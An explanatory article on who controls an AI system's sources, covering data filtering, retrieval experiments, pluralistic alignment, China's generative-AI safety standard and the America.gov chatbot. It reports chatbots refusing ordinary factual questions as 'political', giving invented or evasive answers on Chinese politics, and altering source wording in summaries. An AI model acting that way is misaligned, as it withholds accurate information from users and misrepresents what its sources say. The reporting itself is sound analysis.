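# Approved Lists of Sources and Viewpoints for AI Systems, and the Pluralistic Alternatives

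## What a source policy controls in an AI system

A source policy is the rules for which texts an AI system may learn from, look up or cite. Every chatbot has one, even if it isn't written down. The language models behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini build their answers from patterns in text, and somebody chose that text, whether the company that trained the model, a business that runs a service using it, a government or the user.

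People disagree about who should choose. Under centralised approval, one body decides for all users which sources, models or views are acceptable. Under a pluralistic source policy, the system draws on competing sources, or several parties choose and rate them. Contestation matters a great deal under either approach. It is the ability of people outside the approving body to challenge a source, a rating or an answer and get a change made.

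A chatbot asked whether paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States, best known as Tylenol) is safe in pregnancy will sound rather different depending on which official source it relies on. In September 2025 the US drug regulator, the FDA, began changing the medicine's label to reflect a possible link with autism and ADHD, while conceding that nobody had established a causal relationship. Its European counterpart, the EMA, did not change its advice. *Use of paracetamol during pregnancy unchanged in the EU* reports no evidence that the medicine causes autism in children.

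### Four points of control

Someone who wants to shape what a chatbot tells a pregnant woman about paracetamol can control the training data, the documents the system looks up, the instructions and filters around the model, or whether the model may be released.

Training data are the texts a model learns from before its release. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) explain in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* that the more often an idea appears in these texts, the more likely it is to appear in answers. Developers also give some sources more weight than others, and they guard those weights closely. A source policy can add texts to the training data or remove them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a blocklist flags documents on an unwanted topic (a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons), a small classifier reviews them, and those it confirms stay out of the training data. *Shaping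 capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses medicine as its test case. Its filter removes short stretches of text rather than whole documents, to preserve the biology around them. If it works as intended, the model can still discuss the placenta but can say little about paracetamol.

Controlling sources through training is slow and imprecise. A model whose training ended in August 2025 contains neither regulator's announcement. Search engines can drop a bad page, but Çetin and colleagues find no equally quick and final way to remove its influence from a trained model. Developers adjust trained models with smaller curated datasets and human ratings of answers, but these adjustments may only hide a bias. Filtering training data can also make a model less capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, given enough computing power, training without a filter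 worked best, and large models even benefited from text usually considered poor. This finding is about general performance and doesn't show whether a model will get any particular medical claim right.

Retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them, offers quicker control. Indexing determines which documents the system can find, ranking scores them for relevance, and selection picks the passages that go to the model. An approved list usually acts on the index, so ranking and selection can still favour the FDA over the EMA or the reverse.

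*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested how documents affect a model's answers, using 920 yes-or-no health questions with known answers, each paired with two contradictory documents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 77.5% with no document, 97.5% with the correct one and 64.5% with the incorrect one. With both, it scored 94.5% when the correct document came first and 81.1% when it came second. Two systems with the same approved list could therefore differ by 13 points because of the order of the documents alone. The prompts told the models to answer from the documents, which explains part of the drop caused by incorrect ones, but a chatbot restricted to approved sources works under much the same instruction. Even a correct document can lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 83.3% with no document and 76.7% with the correct one.

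Retrieved text can override what a model learned in training, even when the text is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took clinical questions and the trials that answer them, and replaced the real treatment with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball or a poison such as mustard gas. Nine models, none newer than 2025, mostly accepted the altered trials. The same models answered "uncertain" more readily when they were not shown the trials. Instructions to be sceptical helped only a little: for every model, the share of "uncertain" answers averaged less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. But models sometimes follow their training instead. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes them as inconsistent when retrieved text conflicts with what they learned.

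The instructions and filters around a model affect what users see. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model before the user writes anything. Users normally cannot see it, and a company can change it far faster than it can retrain a model. Input filters check the user's question, and output filters check the answer before it reaches the user. Some chatbots have handled election questions this way, giving a standard disclaimer instead of an answer. An operator worried about liability could do the same for questions about drugs in pregnancy. The system would then suggest that the woman see her doctor, no matter how good the documents in the index were.

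The last point is permission to release. Çetin and colleagues contrast Europe's AI Act, which concentrates on the safety of a product before deployment, with its Digital Services Act, which concentrates on continuing oversight of online platforms. Permission given in advance can miss changes in what a system retrieves later. Suppose a regulator had tested a chatbot in August 2025 and approved its answer on paracetamol. With web retrieval switched on, the chatbot could have cited the FDA's new warning by the end of September, without any change to the model or new permission. Refusing permission, by contrast, removes every answer the model would have given, including the correct ones.

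### Sources, viewpoints and lists

A source policy controls which texts an AI system uses, while a viewpoint rule controls which views it presents, balances or avoids, whatever its sources. For example, "Use only the FDA and the EMA" is a source policy, and "Always give the case for caution as well as the case for treatment" is a viewpoint rule. A chatbot could obey either one while breaking the other.

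Good sources do not determine how an answer frames a problem. Helming and Marsh compare two answers to a question about the best way to reduce urban traffic congestion in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making. One answer recommends congestion pricing as the most efficient solution, and the other recommends more public transport because it serves all income levels. They consider both factually defensible. The answers use different meanings of "best", and an official could approve every source behind both without noticing that a meaning had been chosen.

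Source lists differ in how they treat unlisted sources. A list of permitted sources leaves out a sound new study until someone adds it, while a list of excluded sources lets in a flawed one until someone catches it. With either kind of list, someone still has to check the documents themselves. A list that permits medical journals would have included *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) that reported 18% higher odds of autism after exposure. In September 2026, Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026) objected in a letter to the journal that the signal came from "a single, mis-extracted estimate". Oliveira, Lemos and colleagues (2026), who had written the meta-analysis, published a reply the same day. A list that approves the whole journal includes this exchange, but a list that approves individual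 papers may include the meta-analysis without the objection or the reply.

Control over these lists ranges from tight to loose. At the tight end, a state or another central body issues one official list for everybody. A developer's own list has a narrower reach, since users can switch to a competitor, but approval within the product is just as centralized. Some owners keep control of their lists but give outsiders a procedure for challenging entries. Other systems let users choose their own lists, so one user could choose the EMA and another the FDA. A system with no list still selects sources, because its ranking program puts some pages ahead of others using criteria that nobody has announced.

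### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

A chatbot with access to the whole web can still give everyone the same opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three things that pluralism in a model's answers might mean, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this scheme.

Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic, adapting a term from political science, if its output covers every reasonable answer to a question x. They call this set of answers the window, W(x). A correct answer is one that can be conclusively verified, or with which the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". A claim can therefore enter the window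 on popularity alone, which may suit a question about taxes but looks dangerous for a question about drugs. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. They also allow restrictions from above, such as safety rules, so somebody has to approve what the window contains.

Under steerable pluralism, a model answers a question in a way that faithfully reflects a chosen viewpoint, such as that of a culture, a philosophical school or a set of values. Asked about paracetamol from a strongly precautionary standpoint, it would stress the possible harm, while an answer reflecting EMA advice would stress that the medicine remains an option when clinically needed. Deciding which viewpoints to offer is difficult, and a broad label can reduce the people it describes to a stereotype.

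Distributional pluralism means matching the spread of views in a population. If 30% of a group would give a certain answer, the model gives it 30% of the time. This is useful for piloting a survey or simulating public opinion. It would be a bad way to answer patients, since three in ten would hear whatever 30% of the public believes. The method also requires a target population, and a chatbot with users all over the world has no obvious one.

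Developers have to design for these properties. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard alignment training, which fits a model to human preferences, reduces distributional pluralism. One earlier method for Overton pluralism had several community-specific models contribute views and another model summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the range of views directly.

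### What each side has going for it

The retrieval experiments are the best argument for approval. If one wrong document can lower a model's score from 77.5% to 64.5%, and if models will accept a trial of mustard gas, then anyone who can get a page into the index can change the answer. Vetting the index is a reasonable defence against this manipulation, and it makes answers more reliable when the vetting is sound. Approval also gives users a named body to complain to, which can at least answer for the sources it approved. Users of an unvetted system may never learn where a mistake came from, since Çetin and colleagues report that chatbots mostly give few clickable sources or cite under half of the pages they visit. Even with approved sources, though, it is difficult to check whether an answer follows the text.

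The best argument for openness is that vetting can be unsound. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* holds that the US government's announcement of September 2025 contradicted the major professional bodies and misrepresented the strongest studies. It recounts that the White House published a document headed "FACT: Evidence Suggests Link between Acetaminophen, Autism", and that the announcement included categorical warnings to avoid the medicine. The FDA's own text was milder. This does not prove capture, in which a party controls an approved source and uses it for its own ends, because officials can also err in good faith. But a chatbot confined to US government pages would have lacked the outside material needed to spot the contradiction or the misrepresentation, and systems that share one source can keep repeating its errors. An open arrangement also lets people who disagree for good reasons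 go on disagreeing.

### Three kinds of question

How much weight these arguments deserve depends on the question. An authority settles some questions by deciding them. A tax filing deadline, for example, is whatever date the tax office sets. The official description of a drug is similar. The FDA used to place paracetamol in pregnancy category B, but *A Noisy Signal* explains that the agency has since replaced the letters with narrative summaries. A chatbot that gives the letter as current is out of date, and supplying it with the current official text would correct the error.

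Whether paracetamol causes autism is a question of evidence, which an announcement by the FDA or the EMA cannot settle. Researchers who study it have their own source policies, which affect their results. WSOC TV's *New review finds no link between Tylenol, autism or ADHD* (2026) describes a review of seven meta-analyses, with more than 3 million participants, that found small associations across all the available studies but almost none in the better ones. *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* (D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues, 2026) relies most on studies that compare siblings, which reduce the influence of shared genes and home life. The odds ratio for autism, where 1 means no difference, was 1.08 across all studies with adjusted estimates and 0.98 in the sibling comparisons, and neither was statistically distinguishable from 1. The team registered the review and published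 its criteria, so outsiders can see which studies the criteria let in and that, for instance, a single Swedish study carries 97% of the weight in the sibling result. An approved list in a chatbot seldom comes with this much information for outsiders to examine and dispute.

Whether a tax is fair is a question of value, and so is how much uncertain risk a woman should accept to bring down a mild fever. Evidence can inform such questions but can't settle them, and an authority that rules on them is choosing for other people. The FDA's announcement involved all three kinds of question. It started a label change, which was the agency's to decide. It also described a body of studies, about which the agency could be mistaken. On the question of value, the agency's commissioner said that "the choice still belongs with parents".

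Software can attempt a similar sorting. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a retrieval system that compares documents in pairs, labels each pair as free of conflict or as a factual, temporal or opinion conflict, and handles each type differently. A small classifier trained on 2,400 pairs labels them first and passes doubtful cases to a language model. The temporal label suits a superseded deadline, and the factual and opinion labels roughly match disputes about evidence and value. A sorting error could lead the system to treat the autism question as opinion and present two sides of something the studies largely answer, or to treat the fairness of a tax as fact and present only one side, with a citation.

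## China's safety standard for generative AI services

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI. It sets out much of its source policy as numbers in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The standard covers every stage between a source website and a chatbot's answer, and one of its stated uses is registering AI services with the state.

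### What registration permits

The duty to register comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the government issued in 2023. It applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Before releasing such a service, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two filings, in which companies submit the algorithm to the central CAC and the generative service to a provincial office.

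Once the filing is complete, the company may open the service to the public. A business that builds an app on another company's registered model follows a simpler process. It registers with the local office, which then allows the app to go online, as Beijing's regulator explains in *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026). The app must display the model's name and filing number.

On 31 October 2026 the register held 1,245 services, plus 955 applications built on registered models, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports 346 services in March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of that year. Foreign products also need to register,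 and Apple Intelligence was one of seven services that run on phones in a CAC notice of July 2026, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

Pan and Xu describe "filing" as government approval before release, although the word suggests only notification. A general chatbot needs this approval, which is centralised and applies to the model.

The standard is formally voluntary. The T in "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, while a plain "GB" standard is compulsory. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because according to its introduction the standard is for use in "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation". *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava-based Asia think tank CEIAS, calls the requirements "not merely advisory" because companies need to meet them to get approval. Still, the number of registered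 services is a poor measure of compliance with this standard, because CEIAS counted 611 by November 2025, so about half of today's total were approved under earlier guidance.

### From source to answer

Before collecting data from a web domain, data supplier or open dataset, a company takes a random sample of the content. If more than 5 percent is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. After collection, it samples the material again and must not use it for training if it exceeds the same threshold.

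"Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to 29 risks in four groups. The first group, which the standard labels violations of "the socialist core values concept", includes inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of personal rights such as defamation. Two further risks, inaccurate answers and useless ones, concern services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance, bringing the total to 31.

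Because the rule limits the proportion of objectionable material, a source can pass with a good deal of it. A foreign newspaper that runs critical coverage of Beijing alongside sport and weather might stay under 5 percent. A human rights group's website probably would not, and its harmless pages would be excluded too. The standard sets no sample size for this check, and the assessor reviews at least a tenth of the company's own records instead of sampling the sources again.

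Material from an accepted source must still be filtered to remove offending items, using keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and human spot checks. The assessor then samples the remaining material, and later samples the model's answers.

| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
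| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the total | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test bank, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to the test bank, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

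A keyword library and a bank of test questions support these checks. The library needs at least 10,000 entries and a weekly update, with 200 or more keywords for each of the eight risks under core values and 100 or more for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500 or more entries. The test bank needs at least 2,000 questions and a monthly update, with 50 or more questions on each of those 17 risks and 20 or more on each of the others. The questions must cover every language the service supports, and images, audio and video if the service produces them.

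The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, puts them to the model, and has people judge whether each answer contains any of the 31 risks. The assessor then draws a second set of at least 1,000 questions and checks the answers with keywords and classifiers. In each test, at least 90 percent of the answers must pass. The assessor also draws at least 300 questions from each of two smaller banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, and checks the company's documents and its labelling of generated images and videos. Failing any of these checks means failing the whole output assessment.

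The 90 percent mark applies to the model's answers before the service filters them, so it is less lenient than it looks, since the service can still catch bad answers afterwards. But it is very lenient on individual topics. If a bank of 2,000 questions holds the minimum of 50 on separatism, a draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, and a model could fail all 25 and still pass. The companies also appear to write the questions themselves (CEIAS thinks this most likely for the must-answer bank), so outsiders can learn little from a pass about how the model handles questions left out of the banks.

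### Exclusion, diversity and compulsory answers

So far this looks like a familiar censorship regime with unusually precise paperwork. Some of its provisions fit that description badly.

The standard contains no list of permitted sources. A company may train on any website, foreign or domestic, that passes the sampling and satisfies the rules on copyright, consent and records. A new publisher therefore doesn't need the state's permission for its text to be used in training, provided the company using it does the checks.

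Companies must also increase the diversity of their sources. Each language and each type of data needs several sources, and a company that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. "Foreign" here means from outside mainland China, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The standard sets no ratio of foreign to domestic data, and the assessor will accept a dataset with no foreign material. The sources don't have to differ in opinion, so two party newspapers count as two sources.

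The standard requires a must-answer bank of at least 500 questions, which have to touch on China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them, so a company can't protect itself by making its chatbot refuse every question that mentions Chinese politics. The standard's general rule is that a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others.

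Still, a duty to answer does not guarantee a candid answer. A reply about the political system is also checked against the 31 risks, which include harming the national image. Because the model must answer and only some answers avoid those risks, it is pushed towards the official account more firmly than it would be by a simple ban. A refusal at least leaves the user free to look elsewhere. A specialised model, such as a medical chatbot, may leave Chinese history out of its must-answer bank, but history then moves into the bank of questions it must refuse.

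On accuracy, the standard requires companies to take technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two usually agree, and a chatbot that follows them will give the correct boiling point of water. But the standard doesn't define mainstream perception, explain how to measure it, or specify which of the two takes priority when they conflict. In 2025, American and European regulators gave different advice on paracetamol in pregnancy, and it isn't obvious whose view counts as mainstream. An answer based on sound research that contradicts a common belief would fail the requirement until most people accepted the research.

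On questions of value, "mainstream perception" works as a viewpoint rule because a popular opinion counts as more accurate than an unpopular one. Sorensen and colleagues also gave popularity some weight in their window of reasonable answers, but their window can include the views of sizeable minorities. Enforcement appears light for an ordinary chatbot, because the assessor only checks that the technical documents include measures to improve accuracy. The rule is stricter in fields such as medicine, psychological counselling and finance, where an answer "grossly inconsistent" with scientific knowledge or mainstream perception is itself one of the 31 risks.

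### The list of approved news outlets

China does have a list of permitted sources, but it is part of the rules on news. The Communist Party has long controlled reporting by limiting which outlets may do it. China Media Project's *China updates rules on reposting news* (2021) translates this privilege as "news gathering rights". The CAC extends this control to other websites by listing the outlets whose articles they may legally republish. The August 2025 version of the list names 1,456 government-run outlets, according to the China Media Project (2025).

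The regulator decides which outlets to add to this list and which to remove. The 2021 version had 1,358 outlets, roughly four times as many as the 2016 version, but it dropped Caixin, one of the country's best-known business publications (The Fiji Times, 2021).

The standard does not settle whether the list binds AI services. It does not mention the list, and it applies the same 5 percent test to listed and unlisted outlets. A chatbot that reproduced a news article might count as republishing it under the news rules. Training on the article or summarising it for a user is a different act, and nothing in the standard extends the list to either.

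Practice in 2025 was looser than the list. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined the web pages that five Chinese chatbots retrieved. The ten domains that each chatbot returned most often came to 33 in all, and the national firewall blocks seven of them, including those of the New York Times, Wikipedia and China Digital Times. Commercial interest also shaped retrieval. Baidu's chatbot took 45 percent of its links from Baidu's own domain, and ByteDance's Doubao took 22 percent from ByteDance's news platform.

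Official outlets are now also trying to get their material into AI answers. In December 2026 People's Daily Online, the website of the party's main newspaper, launched a platform called "People's Sources" and a partner programme. The website promises in the title of its announcement, *把权威信源，注入每一次“AI的回答”* (2026), to put authoritative sources into every AI answer. If enough developers join, retrieval could come to work much like a permitted list without a rule requiring one.

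### What Chinese models refuse and get wrong

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five others on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The other five models (three GPT models from OpenAI and two versions of Meta's Llama 2) refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

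The gap in accuracy is less consistent. DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was around 8 percent, within the GPT models' range of 6 to 10 percent. The kinds of errors are more telling than their number. Some answers disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, such as an answer on internet censorship that omitted the Great Firewall and praised lawful management of the internet. Some were invented, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

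Pan and Xu considered whether something other than regulation could explain the gap between the two groups of models. If the Chinese text in the training data were responsible, asking in English should largely fix the problem, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between the two groups. If Chinese developers had weaker technology or different customers, their models should also have done worse on less sensitive topics, but the gap mostly closed on the 30 such topics tested. ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version released before the 2023 Measures took effect.

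That is suggestive, and Pan and Xu don't claim more. They describe the study as observational, warn that it doesn't establish a causal link, and note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness. Training data may still account for part of the gap, since decades of censorship have reduced what Chinese websites contain. Official positions also appear in foreign models' training data.

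Three of the Chinese models date from 2023 and DeepSeek from early 2025. All of them predate the standard, so these results cannot show its effect. CEIAS tested newer models in April 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba and GLM-5 from Zhipu. It asked each model the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics from cuisine to political opposition, and counted how often the answers gave Chinese official positions instead of discussing the country in question.

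On sensitive topics, Kimi did this in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four, whichever country the question was about. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi's answer brought up the leadership of the Communist Party of China within two sentences. Across the ten worst topics, the average rate rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate rose from 8 to 62 percent, while Qwen's stayed near 14 percent in both languages.

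These figures need some caution because Claude scored the answers, each question ran only once per model and language, and the questions went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts that may add their own instructions. CEIAS suspects that regulation caused the pattern. But the developers all work under the same rules, and the English answers from Qwen and GLM-5 mostly stayed on the subject, so the companies' own choices must matter a good deal.

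### Blocking by the service

A test like Pan and Xu's queries the model through a programming interface, so it can miss changes the public website makes to the answer. Ablove and colleagues tested the websites of Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025, from outside mainland China. They asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also recorded the data passing between the server and the browser, which let them see text that users never saw or saw only briefly.

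All five services had filters separate from the model. Some questions were blocked before the model answered. Baidu, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some after the search stage, when the links had already reached the user's computer. In other cases, the service removed a reply after the model had written most or all of it. When a user asked Qwen in English who the leader of China is, the model correctly answered Xi Jinping, but the service showed a content security warning instead. That question seems like a natural candidate for a must-answer bank.

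Filters worked very consistently on questions but less so on answers, because the model words its reply differently each time. Of 349 questions that had an answer blocked, only 29 had it blocked on all five attempts. Results varied even more between companies. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, compared with 117 for Kimi, 88 for DeepSeek, 62 for Qwen and 14 for Doubao.

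The same study shows that a service can combine a fairly open policy on sources with a strict filter. DeepSeek searched the web for only about 15 percent of the questions that got past its first filter. It delivered an answer 22 percent of the time when it searched, compared with 88 percent when it didn't. Foreign pages may have brought in wording that the output filter catches, or the service may have searched mainly for sensitive questions. Either way, DeepSeek's ability to retrieve a New York Times article was of little use to readers if the answer based on it disappeared.

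These filters are part of the website, so a developer abroad who downloads an open model doesn't get them, but does get whatever the company trained into the model.

### Safety, stability and the objections

The official case for the standard is that generative AI has spread quickly, brought new risks and needs a safety baseline. That baseline includes protecting national unity and social stability, as well as protecting people from fraudulent use of their likeness, leaks of personal data and discrimination. Much of the list would be unremarkable in another country's rules. The thresholds are public, companies must offer a channel for complaints and set time limits for handling them, and the limit on refusals protects users from companies that would rather not answer.

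The main objection is that, alongside those ordinary harms, the list includes categories that can cover accurate reports. "Harming the national image" has the same standing as promoting terrorism, though an accurate report can harm a country's image. "False and harmful information" can also cover the truth. If officials wrongly deny an outbreak of disease, true reports of it may count as false until they change their minds, and a source that carried many such reports could fail the 5 percent test.

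A user can complain to the company about an answer, but the standard gives an excluded publisher no procedure for finding out about its exclusion or challenging it. CEIAS notes that the keyword lists are not public. Pan and Xu write that people who already know the politics lose little from a refusal, while those who come to a chatbot for basic facts may not realise that anything is missing. Refusals can affect even tourists. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice on one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao.

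CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly. Still, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the register, so most of these products were presumably never registered. In an earlier campaign, in 2025, BaiChuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and wrote stricter rules for what it collects from the web, according to a CAC account quoted by Pan and Xu.

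## America.gov, a chatbot limited to official sources

Unlike China's standard, America.gov has a list of permitted sources for its chatbot. President Trump launched the US government service on 29 September 2026. The chatbot answers only from official government sources, of which it has more than 29,000, according to Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. The service is meant to spare people from searching thousands of federal websites. Someone who wants to renew a passport can type or speak a question and get an answer with its sources attached. The site handles questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and doesn't require an account.

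The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, runs it (Schrader, 2026, *Trump’s A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies’ words*). Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok supply the models. At launch the chatbot could only give information. The plan for 2027 is to add transactions such as applying for a passport or enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Trump has signed an order requiring agencies to help connect their services, but Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, considers it unclear whether and when this will work.

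America.gov is an example of centralised approval within a single product. Nobody has to use it, and its list doesn't bind any other chatbot, but its answers carry the government's name. The site describes itself as politically neutral, and a separate federal rule requires the models that agencies buy to be neutral.

### The first two days

On launch day, reporters asked the chatbot about subjects the president often gets wrong. *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, lists some of the answers. The chatbot answered that official sources do not show widespread fraud changing the outcome of the 2020 election. Asked about a third term for Trump, it cited the Constitution's two-term limit. It attributed recent global warming largely to greenhouse gases, and it used the name "Department of Defense",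 which Trump had tried to replace with "Department of War".

Legum tested the chatbot on the president's claims about prices. Trump had said two days earlier that grocery prices had come way down since Joe Biden was in office. On Tuesday morning the chatbot, citing Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, answered that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025.

While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election again, and this time the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of a felony. By the afternoon it was also refusing the question about grocery prices. Legum writes that by the evening it was answering "these kinds of questions" again, but he doesn't say whether that included the one about groceries.

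On Wednesday, different users got different answers. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) describes asking the chatbot at about 9:15 in the morning who won in 2020. It refused to answer, replying that it did not provide political commentary, and it gave similar replies about the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot answered on election fraud on Tuesday but refused on Wednesday. Yet on Wednesday it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, again citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics. When Lotz's article came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers about 2020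 again.

The White House responded that the site would continue to be updated to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". It did not say whether anyone had changed the settings. The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails.

### What might have caused the refusals

Legum's subtitle calls the chatbot "censored", which may be right, but nobody has established why it answers as it does. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, offered Lotz some innocent explanations. A question about an election may be close to the limit of what a model treats as too political, so whether it answers depends on chance. Gemini and Grok may have different limits. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours and may give them to later users. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent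 AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

Stored answers can't be the whole explanation. The chatbot could give many people the same stored refusal, but something has to produce the first one, and an answer stored for two hours can't last from Tuesday to Wednesday morning. Chance would explain the difference between New Jersey and Arkansas, but it is less convincing for Lotz, whose three quite different questions were all refused at around the same time. A common cause seems more likely there, which could be a new instruction or the stricter of the two models.

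Inconsistency doesn't rule out deliberate filtering either. The Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues tested filter answers on purpose, yet they seldom blocked the answer to a question every time. The reporters asked America.gov only a few times each. They could have separated chance from a change in the settings by asking the same question a hundred times an hour and tracking the proportion of refusals. A published system prompt with a dated record of changes would have been better still, but when Axios asked the chatbot about its instructions, it replied that it could not share them.

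### How an approved list can embarrass its owner

The president's own website could contradict him using sources his government had approved because nobody wrote those sources to agree with him. The two-term limit dates from 1951, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published price data under presidents of both parties, and Trump's own first administration judged the 2020 election clean. A government that approves its agencies' records as a whole also accepts whatever earlier officials put in them.

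Officials can change the records, as the CDC did when it rewrote its page on vaccines and autism in 2025, but they have to do this agency by agency, and outsiders can compare the new page with the old one. Instructing the chatbot which questions to answer is much quicker. The instruction applies to every agency's records at once and leaves their web pages unchanged, so outsiders have no revised page to compare with an earlier one. On 30 September, the chatbot could still use the government's price data to answer a question about inflation, but some users couldn't find out from it who won the 2020 election.

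The chatbot wrongly treated some factual questions as requests for commentary. Congress settled who won the 2020 election when it officially counted the states' electoral votes, and the government employs statisticians who can use evidence to answer whether grocery prices have fallen. There is a respectable case for refusing political questions, since a service for passports and pensions doesn't have to judge arguments about the president, and a narrow remit would treat all parties alike if applied consistently. But the chatbot was inconsistent, correcting the president on inflation the day after it had refused to discuss groceries.

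A later test gives clearer evidence that an answer can change while its source stays the same. On launch day Trump also signed an order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". A week later Schrader put about 40 questions to the chatbot, mostly about the arts. A National Endowment for the Arts web page encourages "artificial intelligence (AI) competency", which the chatbot summarized as "Super Intelligence (SI) competency". When Schrader asked for the exact text, the chatbot quoted the page correctly and attributed its own wording to the order. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this order is public and the wording matches it.

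The substitution did little harm. A summary of the copyright rules contained the same substitution but was otherwise accurate, and the chatbot rejected three false premises that Schrader had planted. The answers about the Smithsonian, the national museum group, are more troubling. Schrader asked which of its artworks had been removed or altered because of political pressure. The chatbot replied that it could not verify an official list, and that allegations in other sources were not the same as a Smithsonian finding. Both points are correct, but an institution under political pressure may be reluctant to publish a finding about it, and a list of official sources excludes the journalists and critics who would publish one.

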